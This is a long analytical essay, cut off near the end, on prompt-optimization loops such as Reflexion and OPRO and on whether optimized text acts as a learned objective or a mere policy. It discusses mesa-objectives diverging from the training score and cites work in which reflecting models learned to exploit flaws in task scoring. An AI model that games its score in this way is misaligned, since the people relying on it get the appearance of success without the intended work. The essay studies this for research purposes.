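# Verbal reinforcement and text optimization against a fixed score: does stored text become an objective or only a policy?

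## Text as a parameter, the score outside it, and the difference between a policy and an objective

Verbal reinforcement and text optimization improve a system built on a language model by rewriting text that the model reads, while leaving the model itself unchanged. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and on the prompt, which is the text that a developer or user supplies. The prompt may contain an instruction ("answer the customer politely"), worked examples, or notes from earlier attempts. Changing a few words in it can alter what the same model does on every later input.

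Retraining a model takes money and data, and the companies behind many of the strongest models sell access through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Developers can instead adjust the prompt, which serves as a text parameter. A score, meaning a number or verdict from outside the text, determines whether a new version beats the old one. After enough rounds, the text may reflect much of what the score rewards. But a high score doesn't establish whether the text contains a goal that the system pursues or only instructions that happen to score well.

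### The shared loop

Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, describe a nearly minimal version of the loop. They treat a frozen model as a function whose parameter is text. In each round, the model answers a small batch of training examples using the current text. Another language model, the optimizer model, then receives the examples, the model's answers, the correct answers and the current text, and writes the next version. Their experiments use 100 data points and batches of ten, so one pass through the data allows ten rewrites.

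Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, has a convenient notation for the result. Write $p$ for the text, $x$ for an input, $y$ for an output and $q$ for the frozen model. Then

$$\pi_p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid p, x)$$

The left-hand side is a policy: a rule for what to do in each situation, here in the form of a probability for each possible output. Rewriting $p$ yields a different policy although $q$ has not moved. One round of the loop is then

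$$p_{t+1} = O(p_t, \tau_t, s_t), \qquad s_t = S(x_t, y_t)$$

where $O$ is the optimizer model, $\tau_t$ stands for the traces (records of what the system did in round $t$) and $s_t$ for the scores it earned. The detail that matters is a missing subscript. The text changes from round to round, and $S$ does not.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) states the aim of the exercise as a search for the prompt with the highest expected score, with the weights held constant and a limited budget of trial runs:

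$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\left[S(x, y)\right], \qquad y \sim \pi_p(\cdot \mid x)$$

In this formula, $p^*$ only has to be a text under which the model's outputs score well. It does not have to mention or describe $S$. This fits how *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes its own system, an early one of this kind, as policy optimization in natural language.

The score can influence the text through selection or through the content of the feedback. Many loops select by testing a new version on held-out examples and keeping it only if it beats its predecessor. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose system for optimizing prompts, program code and other text, in which the feedback contains more than a score. The evaluator (whatever computes the score) gives the optimizer model both the score and "side information", such as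 error messages, timings and written criticism. In comparisons across three domains, the search converged four to six times faster with useful side information than with the score alone. Selection alone can only favour texts that happen to work. Feedback in words matters for the question of goals because it may describe the criterion itself, and the optimizer model can then copy that description into $p$.

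### Outside the model, and fixed

Two properties of a score are easy to confuse. A score can be *outside* the model, meaning that no language model computes it, and it can be *fixed*, meaning that the loop never rewrites its rule.

An answer key is both fixed and external to the model. When Shinn and colleagues test their system on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compares each answer with the stored one and returns success or failure. A judge model with a constant instruction ("rate this reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness") is also fixed, in the sense that its instruction doesn't change between rounds. But its ratings reflect the biases and blind spots of a language model, and sometimes that model is grading its own replies.

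Tests that the model writes for itself are harder to classify, because only part of the evaluation happens outside the model. For programming problems, Shinn and colleagues have the model write up to six small tests and then check its own program against them. The computer runs the tests, but their content comes from the model. If the model misreads the problem, it can put the same mistake into both the program and the tests, and the wrong program passes. Among programs that passed the self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, a comparable set. On MBPP, the method did slightly worse than the plain model.

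Some loops rewrite the evaluator as well. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a critic model grade the answers while a second loop revised the critic's prompt. Wahi distinguishes fixed-evaluator adaptation from evaluator–policy co-adaptation. Under co-adaptation, $S$ needs a subscript because it can change between rounds, and a rise in the score from one round to the next may reflect a better text or a more lenient critic.

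A fixed score can still be consistently wrong. Wahi uses the term "proxy gap" for the amount by which the expected score exceeds the value of the work it is supposed to measure.

### Optimized to do something, and optimizing for something

The standard vocabulary for the difference between a policy and an objective comes from work on neural networks, where the adjustable part is the weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. Its example is a bottle cap, which has a purpose because a designer searched among possible shapes for one that keeps water in, but which does no searching itself.

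They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that rate highly on an objective represented inside the system. The process that produces a system chooses among candidate systems according to a *base objective*. If the resulting system is itself an optimizer, it chooses among outputs according to its own objective, which they call the *mesa-objective*. The two objectives can differ. In their example, a training process rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both score perfectly in training, but an agent that seeks red things can fail in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

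In the case of text, the outer process is the loop, the base objective is $S$, and the product is the frozen model together with $p$. A learned objective here is a criterion that the system has acquired through feedback, uses to rank outcomes, and will find new ways to satisfy when the old ones fail. A policy has no such criterion to guide it to new responses, though it can perform very well even if it consists entirely of responses that worked before.

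Text is legible and weights are not, but this helps less than one might expect in deciding whether stored text is an objective or only a policy, because the grammar of a sentence does not determine its function. "Maximize customer satisfaction" may act on a model as little more than a cue for a cheerful tone, while "offer a refund if the parcel is late" may lead a capable model to infer why the company offers refunds and to act on that reason in cases the sentence does not cover.

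In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is distinguished by the fact that it would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set another price if its customers reacted differently and the firm knew it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider.

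Their example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the strip is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is then moved so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after cheese will switch to left, provided it can learn about the change. If it can't, the experiment shows nothing, because even a mouse that wants only cheese would have no reason to switch.

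Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat alone is not an agent on this account, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent but say that the policy it produces, once frozen, generally is not one.

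A working text-optimization loop, taken as a whole, passes this kind of test almost trivially, because $p$ changes if we change what $S$ rewards and run the loop again. Whether $\pi_p$ passes after the loop has stopped is an open question. The answer is less clear-cut than for the frozen policies that Kenton and colleagues had in mind, because a frozen language model can respond immediately to a change in the world described in its input. Whether it does so may depend on what $p$ contains.

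### Why watching the system is not enough

A hypothetical customer-service assistant is scored by the average number of stars that customers give. A refund earns 5 stars, and a correct answer without a refund earns 4. After the loop runs for a while, the assistant gives a refund in every conversation.

An assistant that gives a refund in every conversation could be after stars, but it could also be after refunds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how bad this ambiguity is. They split behaviour into two hidden parts, a reward function, which captures what the agent values, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the same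 policy whatever reward function it is given.

So the refunding assistant's behavior is consistent with a love of stars and a competent planner, a hatred of stars and a planner that gets everything backwards, or indifference to stars and a planner that refunds by reflex. The assistant also perfectly maximizes a reward defined as 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a bottle cap, which perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the degenerate explanations are among the simplest.

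This is the reason to intervene rather than only observe, though interventions do not fully solve the problem. Even behaviour under ten altered conditions is consistent with any reward if we assume a strange enough planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that observation cannot supply. The proofs by Kenton and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent responds as well as possible to each change. We can learn something from interventions here with a weaker assumption, that the same model with the same text does not switch from competent to perverse planning because a price changed.

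### Four tests for a stored text

The tests below adapt the interventions of Kenton and colleagues, and the internal criterion of Hubinger and colleagues, to text that a loop has written. These adapted versions are not established tests.

The *changed-score test* alters the score, runs the loop again and checks whether the text changes accordingly, which shows whether the text depends on that particular score. The *removed-score test* removes the evaluator and examines what the stored text alone makes the system do. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, a system's outputs no longer depend on the base objective, and the same holds for a stored prompt. If the good behaviour disappears when the evaluator is removed, live feedback rather than the text was producing it.

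Neither of these separates a policy from an objective. For that one needs the *changed-means test*: leave the text alone and alter the world so that the recorded actions no longer reach the old result. A policy repeats the actions, while an objective leads to new ones. The loop has to be off during this test, or the optimizer model will do the adapting and the stored text will get the credit. The *ranking test*, finally, asks whether any part of the system compares options by how well they satisfy the stored text. This is the closest to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, for whom being an optimizer is a matter of internal structure and not of behaviour. It is also the hardest to carry out when the comparing, if there is any, happens inside the weights. (They add in a footnote that internal search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, so a negative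 result on this test is not final.)

Suppose the loop in the refund example could have ended with either of two texts, "give refunds" or "get high ratings". While refunds earn 5 stars, both texts lead the assistant to give a refund every time. Then customers grow suspicious of easy money, and refunds fall to 2 stars while plain help still earns 4. The assistant can see recent ratings in its input.

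| Stored text | Refunds earn 5 | Refunds earn 2, text held constant | Refunds earn 2, loop runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give refunds" | 5 | 2 | 4, after a rewrite |
| "Get high ratings" | 5 | 4 | 4, no rewrite needed |

The middle column is the changed-means test. The assistant stays at 2 with the text "give refunds" but moves to plain help and reaches 4 with "get high ratings". In the last column both systems reach 4, so anyone who saw only that column would conclude that the two texts have the same effect.

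The last column also shows how the changed-score test can mislead. "Get high ratings" refers to the score itself, so the fact that it did not change when refunds lost their value does not show that it is independent of the score. Changing such a text requires replacing what it refers to, for example by scoring the assistant on the number of conversations it closes per hour. If the loop then arrives at "close conversations quickly", the text depended on the score all along.

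MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' definition gives only a yes or a no. Their graded alternative measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. With two directions open to it, a mouse that always heads for the cheese gets the maximum score of ln 2, about 0.69. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time gets 0.19, and one that moves at random gets 0.

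In the refund example, an assistant that always refunds scores 0.69 on the measure for the goal of earning stars when refunds are worth 5 stars. It still scores 0.69 when refunds are worth 2 and are the worst option, because the measure treats reliable failure as just as goal-directed as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues note this and mention a signed variant, which would give −0.69 in the second case. Only comparing the two conditions, with the text held constant, shows that the assistant was not pursuing stars.

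Real models will be harder to classify than invented ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in small grid worlds and gave it a goal in the prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, which is the kind of flexible behavior an objective should produce. But a key that opened nothing also influenced the agent. The paper conjectures that training had left an association between keys and progress, as in video games, which the goal in the prompt did not fully override. Any test of a stored text therefore tests the text and the model together.

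### Text that hardly depends on the score

A third possibility, besides a policy fitted to the score or an objective, is that the text merely brings out good habits the model already had, such as working through a problem before answering. The loop might then have found the text under almost any sensible score.

Melcer and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They optimized prompts for hard science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with made-up operators, and in some runs they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones. If the text were following the score, accuracy on the real test questions should have dropped, but it did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks. In a longer run of a hundred rewrites on consistently wrong answers, the system did not learn the wrong answers either. They attribute this to the prompts mostly conveying the format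 of the task and general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short enough, and rarely anything specific to a question.

That comes close to a changed-score test with a negative result, but many of the runs adopted each new prompt without checking it against a score. In those runs, the wrong answers could act only through the optimizer model's interpretation of them, and a strong model may have recognized them as wrong. The comparisons with 30 trials each had roughly a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, and those with five trials had only a 12% chance. Feedback did matter on the liar puzzles, where leaving out the correct answers reduced accuracy in the runs that skipped the check. Bad feedback can also do harm, as in a production system Wahi mentions, where corrupted labels led the loop to delete correct compliance rules.

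*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) found a similar tolerance. Flipping 20% or 40% of the external verdicts left performance close to the clean setting. The paper attributes this to a second stream of feedback on individual turns of the conversation, which did not depend on the external verdict. Part of the guidance therefore came from a model's own judgment of what makes a good turn.

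More recently, Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three published optimizers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, on HotPotQA. The starting prompt told the model to output only a data object. All three optimizers produced prompts that made the model reason in prose first, although the prompts usually still contained the original instruction, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%. The reasoning plausibly contributed to this gain, but Han and Kim did not test its effect in isolation. The experiment also hints that the prompts were only loosely fitted to the score. Every output was cut off at 200 tokens (word fragments), both during and after optimization, and between 14% and 47% of responses hit the limit before reaching an answer. A prompt closely fitted to that score would have kept the reasoning short.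 With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same prompts produced exactly correct answers 55% to 64% of the time.

Good prompting habits don't help equally on every task, so an optimizer still needs the score to choose among edits. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) analysed thousands of successive prompt edits by type. Edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about six percentage points on tasks with sequential steps, and edits that added irrelevant material were associated with a loss of the same size. Only these two of sixty associations survived correction for multiple testing, and they don't establish causation, because an optimizer may favour certain edits when a prompt is already failing. On mathematics, most kinds of edit were associated with slightly lower scores, perhaps because the models began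 at 97% and had little room to improve.

How widely the third possibility applies probably depends on what the task requires that the model lacks. Xiao and colleagues observe that prompt optimizers often end with a generic instruction, but in their own experiments the text usually came to describe the pattern in the data. It had to, because a general habit of careful thought can't reveal the slope of a particular line through a hundred points. Nor can it reveal that the customers like refunds, so a loop that raises the assistant's rating from 4 stars to 5 must have added to the text either that fact or an instruction to find it out.

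## Reflexion: written self-criticism carried from one attempt to the next

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) gives an agent several attempts at the same task. After each failure, the agent writes a short note about what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with that note in the prompt. The note is the text parameter, and it is used only for the task that produced it, unlike the memories that some later agents keep across many users or tasks.

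The system has three parts. The Actor is a language model that attempts the task, either by reasoning to an answer or by alternating thoughts and actions in a simulated environment (a pattern called ReAct). The Evaluator scores the attempt. The Self-Reflection model, another prompted language model, explains the failure. One round goes like this:

1. The Actor reads the task and the memory, which starts empty, and produces a trajectory: the full record of its thoughts, its actions and the environment's responses.
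2. The Evaluator reads the trajectory and returns a score, usually just success or failure.
3. If the Evaluator accepts, the loop stops. If it rejects, the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a reflection.
4. The system adds the reflection to the memory, drops the oldest one if the memory is full, resets the environment and returns to step 1.

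The memory usually holds one to three reflections, because the models of 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once. In the notation of the previous section, the update is

$$p_{t+1} = \mathrm{last}_k\big(p_t,\; R(\tau_t, s_t, p_t)\big), \qquad k \in \{1, 2, 3\}$$

where $R$ is the Self-Reflection model and $\mathrm{last}_k$ keeps the $k$ most recent reflections. Nothing in this rule compares one reflection with another. A reflection that led to a second failure stays in the prompt until newer ones push it out. The score tells the system when to write and when to stop, but a bare "failure" carries no explanation, so the model has to work out from the trajectory why the attempt failed.

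### The mug and the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues print one episode in enough detail to check what the reflection contributed. It comes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The task in the prompt is to "examine the mug with the desklamp" in a room with two desks, several shelves and many drawers.

In the first attempt, the agent searches the drawers and then finds a mug on desk 1, where a lamp also stands. It picks up the mug, walks to desk 2, which has no lamp, and twice tries to switch one on. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails. The reflection that follows has five sentences:

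| Content of the sentence | Type | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The plan was to find a mug, then find and use a lamp | Record of the old plan | The agent writes down the same plan again |
| The task says to examine the mug with the lamp | Goal, copied from the task prompt | The task prompt still states it |
| The agent should have looked for the lamp first | Diagnosis | The agent takes the mug first, as before |
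| The lamp was on desk 1 | Fact about the room | The agent goes straight to desk 1 |
| Next time, go to desk 1, find the lamp, then look for the mug | New plan | The agent follows the first step |

The second attempt succeeds in three actions, but the transcript doesn't support the paper's explanation that the agent corrected the order of its search. The first attempt failed because the agent walked away from the lamp, and the second succeeded with the mug and lamp in their original order. The useful part of the reflection was apparently the lamp's location.

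That location is a means to the goal, which is stated in the task prompt. The agent rereads the prompt at every attempt, and the memory never replaces it. The reflection also repeats the goal, so an agent that had only the memory might still work out what to do, though the agent in this episode never had to.

### Evaluators and results in 2023

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when a struggling agent should give up. Shinn and colleagues therefore tried two evaluators, a language model that judged the attempt and a hand-written rule that ended it if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. HotPotQA used the answer key and the programming tasks used the self-written tests, both described earlier.

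| Task | Evaluator | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | Hand-written rule | about 75% | 97% (130 tasks) |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 | Answer key | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | Self-written tests | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python | Self-written tests | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| LeetCode Hard, 40 problems | Self-written tests | 7.5% | 15.0% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The HumanEval result was a record at the time, and the TextGrad paper later compared its own method with Reflexion on LeetCode problems.

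The loss on MBPP follows from the stopping rule. The agent submits a program as soon as it passes the self-written tests, even if the program is wrong. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, against 1.4% on HumanEval. The opposite error was more common. Of the programs that failed the self-written tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider this error less harmful because the agent can still identify the test as faulty and keep its program.

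On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request, the Reflexion experiment ended after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections were not helpful either. Reflexion attributes this to the variety of search queries the task demands. A weaker open model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without reflection, so the method also needs a model that can write useful corrections.

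Shinn and colleagues measured the effect of the written reflection separately from the effect of seeing the last attempt. On HotPotQA questions with the relevant articles supplied, they gave one agent the record of its last attempt and another agent the record plus a reflection. The agent with the reflection scored eight percentage points higher.

### Fifty Rust problems

The paper's most informative ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) uses the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved the following shares:

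| | No reflection | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **No self-written tests** | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| **Self-written tests** | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Only the combination of tests and reflection beat the plain model. Without tests, the agent could not check whether its program already worked and could not stop early, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs. With tests but no reflection, the agent detected errors but did not use that information in its repairs.

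This suggests that the reflections did not contain the standard for a correct program. If a reflection had contained a usable standard, the agent could have checked its program against it and left a good one alone. The tests provided that check, and the reflections helped the agent repair programs that failed. The objective itself originates in the task prompt. The model derived the tests from the problem description, which the Actor also reads, so they are a checkable but sometimes mistaken version of the prompt's goal.

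The experiment can't support a much stronger conclusion than this. Removing the tests took away both the standard of correctness and the signal to stop, and the results don't show which loss lowered the score. The sample is also small, so a difference of eight points is only four problems. In the most favourable case, the full system solved every problem that the plain model solved, plus four more. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur one time in eight. The eight-problem gap between the two reflecting agents is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one model, one language and a deliberately difficult selection of problems.

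### The oracle objection

An evaluator that knows the right answer can improve results even if the reflections are worthless. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this objection to Reflexion and similar methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, an oracle (the answer key) stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

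With the answer key, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% on the same 100 HotPotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues used. Without it, accuracy fell to 43% after two rounds. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and to 89.0% without it. The largest drop was GPT-3.5's, from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning and often replaced right answers with wrong ones. With the key, right answers are never replaced, so accuracy can only rise or stay level.

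An example in the appendix to the Reflexion paper shows how little reasoning such a gain may require. The agent is asked whether the musician Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. It answers Doherty and is told that this is incorrect. On its second attempt, it counts seven bands for each but concludes that Craig has been in more, which is marked correct. Because there are only two options, learning that the first answer was incorrect is enough to identify the right one, whatever the agent writes afterwards.

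The objection has good replies, but they narrow the claims that can be made for Reflexion. Some tasks provide reliable feedback while the system is in use, such as a program crash or an error returned by other software. Huang and colleagues criticize reasoning without outside feedback, so their objection doesn't cover these cases. It also doesn't fully cover the HumanEval result. The agent never saw the hidden tests that decided its final grade, so it had to write its own, and running them gave it real information about its program.

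Letting the model decide when to stop can also disable the loop without anyone noticing. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran Reflexion on mathematics problems without ever showing the model the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged its answers correct on all 300 questions, so it never wrote a reflection and answered each question only once. When Mirzaei forced it to reflect and retry three times, it did no better than sampling several answers and taking the most common one with the same amount of compute. At seven billion parameters, forced reflection was still significantly worse than sampling.

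A fair way to test the oracle objection is to give the same oracle to an agent that retries without reflection. If the oracle accounts for the whole gain, that agent should do as well as Reflexion.

### Reflection against another try

Shinn and colleagues ran a version of this test. On HotPotQA, their agents without reflection retried the questions they had failed, with some randomness in their outputs, and solved none of them, which made reflection seem necessary.

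*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and got a very different result. The agent answered 36% of the 100 HotPotQA questions on the first attempt. By the fifth, plain retrying had raised this to 50% and Reflexion to 49%. On ALFWorld, plain retrying reached 74.6% after six attempts and Reflexion reached 76.1%. Neither difference between the two methods is distinguishable from chance.

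The reflections changed the agent's behavior, though the totals don't show it. On ALFWorld, Reflexion solved 15 tasks that plain retrying missed but failed on 13 that plain retrying solved. In other runs, Bai and colleagues let the system write reflections as usual but randomly hid them from some attempts. The agent exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in 10.9% of attempts when it could see the reflections and in 37.6% when it couldn't. Seeing the reflections thus led it to try new sequences more often, but most of those failed too. Hiding the reflections from a quarter of the attempts gave the highest final success rate, 81.3%, perhaps because the agent sometimes needed to set aside its own explanation.

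Their main comparison tests three newer models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. Reflexion and retrying each get six attempts in total, and they share the first one. Reflexion did better than retrying in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, it solved 55% of the tasks, compared with 39% for retrying, a clear gain on a benchmark where the 2023 system had made no progress. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, it did slightly worse than retrying on both benchmarks. Whether reflection helps seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the task.

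For small models that write code, it can do harm. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, allowed up to eight retries on a set of Python problems and stopped each run at the first program that passed the real tests. After a failure, the model saw either the original problem alone, its failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, the program with the test output, or all of this with an instruction to diagnose the failure in writing first. These were the shares of problems solved:

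| Model size (parameters) | Problem alone | Failed program and notice | With test output | With written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Verma attributes the losses to anchoring. A model that sees its failed program produces nearly the same program again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it starts afresh. Written diagnosis reduces this tendency but uses between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many tokens as starting afresh. The measured effect of test output depends on the baseline. For the smallest model, test output seems to add 12 points compared with a single attempt, but it subtracts six compared with blind retrying.

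The penalty shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and Bai and colleagues used small or inexpensive models, so these results are probably weak evidence about the strongest models. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested a wider range of models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and used a language model as the evaluator. Reflexion helped only marginally when the agents had to control several household devices, but showed promise when they had to respond to failures such as a power cut.

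Repetition is a common weakness of reflections. On an open-ended task, *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that reflection raised every model's pass rate, but about 85% of the attempts that followed a reflection repeated the original type of failure. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined public logs from a Reflexion run on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed reflection, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones.

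Dixit and colleagues also claim that none of the 121 reflections in those 16 tasks mentions the object the task is about. This is doubtful. They identified each task by matching its number in the logs to a game file, but all 14 reflections about one supposed mug task concern a tomato and a microwave. The logs list that task as eventually solved, and an agent pursuing a tomato could hardly have solved a task about a mug. A mismatch in the numbering would explain both facts. The same matching underlies their evidence that memory did harm, which is that two tasks took seven and eight trials in the logs but one trial without memory.

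The 2023 scores have held up fairly well. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiments and reached 89.4% on HumanEval, against the reported 91.0%, and 44% on HotPotQA, against 51%. But the claim that the written reflections produced most of the gain has weakened.

### Reflections trained into the weights

The original Reflexion system never rewards a good reflection. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) adds that reward. When a model fails a task, writes a reflection and then succeeds, the training method adjusts the model's weights to make that kind of reflection more likely. It rewards only the words of the reflection, not the correct answer that followed. An outside checker determines what counts as success.

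The training also improved answers that involved no reflection. On a puzzle where the solver must combine given numbers into an equation with a given result, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate rose from 6.0% to 34.9%, and reached 45.0% when the model could reflect and retry. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to write better reflections improved the model's reasoning in general.

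Others use reflections as a temporary aid that they remove before or after training. *Re-ReST* (2024) needs feedback only during training, and reports a gain of 14.1 points on ALFWorld over training on the agent's own attempts without reflection. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model corrective advice, lets it continue from its mistake, and keeps the continuation only if a checker confirms that it completes the task. The method then deletes the advice from the training example, so that the model learns to act as if it had read the advice. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) goes further and trains agents on their own written accounts of past attempts, without reinforcement learning.

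*R³L* (2026) builds reflection and retrying into reinforcement learning. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model earned a higher reward on its second attempt than on its first in 73.9% of cases on ALFWorld and 36.5% on WebShop. Some of this improvement may again come from having another try, since the comparison is with the first attempt.

If one of these methods trains the lessons into a system's weights, no stored text is left to classify, and we face Hubinger and colleagues' original question of whether the trained system has acquired an objective. Using a checker to select among reflections also puts more pressure on them to fit the score than the 2023 Reflexion loop did.

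### Applying the four tests

No one has run the changed-score test on Reflexion by replacing the evaluator and comparing the reflections, but flaws in the HotPotQA answer key provide an accidental substitute. Ozer and colleagues describe a question about a brewery in Escondido, California. Their agent, a version of Reflexion in which several critics debate each failure, answered "Stone Brewing Co." The key accepts only "Stone Brewing", so the evaluator returned a failure. By the fifth attempt the agent had abandoned its correct answer and was still searching when it ran out of actions. On another question, though, it gave the same reasonable answer in all five attempts, even though the evaluator marked it wrong each time.

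*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) comes closer to a deliberate test. Models trained to be helpful and honest learned to exploit flaws in a task's scoring after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts. Reflection can therefore lead a model toward what the score rewards, even where this departs from the intended task.

The removed-score test is easier to approximate, because the Actor on HotPotQA isn't told whether its answer is correct until it has submitted it. During the second attempt, it has only the task and the reflection from the first. In the rerun by Bai and colleagues, the agent with a reflection scored one percentage point higher on the second attempt than the agent without one. A full version of the test would save the reflections from a longer run and give the agent one final attempt with no evaluator to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues removed the answer key throughout,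 which also took away the feedback the model needed to write good reflections, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the stored text.

Nobody has run the changed-means test on Reflexion either. In the mug episode, the test would involve moving the lamp to desk 2 after the agent had written its reflection. The agent would presumably go to desk 1, find no lamp and search elsewhere, because the task prompt still requires one. The experimenter would have to remove the task prompt as well to learn whether the reflection alone could guide that search.

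Research on other kinds of memory shows how stored text could fail. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a friend's payment address, sends money and stores the address. The friend's details later change, and when the agent is asked to pay the friend again, it reuses the stored address without checking it and sends the money to a stranger. *Experience Rot* (2026) studies this problem by keeping an agent's stored experience constant while changing the environment. It also cites a related result in which agents with stored workflows lost 11 to 14 points after a web interface changed. In both cases the memory preserves an action that used to work, as a policy does.

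The visible parts of Reflexion do not pass the ranking test. The Evaluator compares attempts with an answer key, a rule or a set of tests, never with the memory, and the Actor produces one attempt at a time. Bai and colleagues built an alternative, VEX², that compares options in writing. After each failure, a model lists possible strategies and divides the remaining attempts among them. This beat plain retrying in all six of their settings, by 1.6 to 17 points. But the model weighs the strategies by how likely they are to complete the task, so the criterion still comes from the task prompt. None of these experiments can detect whether the Actor in either system silently compares options against its stored notes.

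Ozer and colleagues found one case in which a reflection introduced a new goal. A programming problem called "double_the_difference" asks for the sum of the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference between the elements, apparently guessing from the name. It then rewrote the whole program to do that, although the correct description was still available. The stored text replaced the objective in the task prompt through a misreading, and the hidden tests would have marked the result as wrong.

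## OPRO: a model proposes instructions from a list of past scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting. OPRO keeps the instructions that scored best and shows them, with their scores, to the model that writes the next ones, whereas a Reflexion agent keeps its most recent notes whether or not they helped. A run produces one short instruction that a developer can attach to every question of a certain kind, so the instruction has to work on questions that weren't used in the run.

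### One step of the loop

OPRO uses two language models. The optimizer model writes instructions, and the model that Yang and colleagues call the scorer answers a set of training questions with each new instruction in its prompt. The scorer is the frozen model $q$ from the first section. Its name is slightly misleading, because it only answers the questions and doesn't judge anything. An instruction's score is its training accuracy, the share of the scorer's answers that match the answer key.

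The optimizer model reads a *meta-prompt*, which contains:

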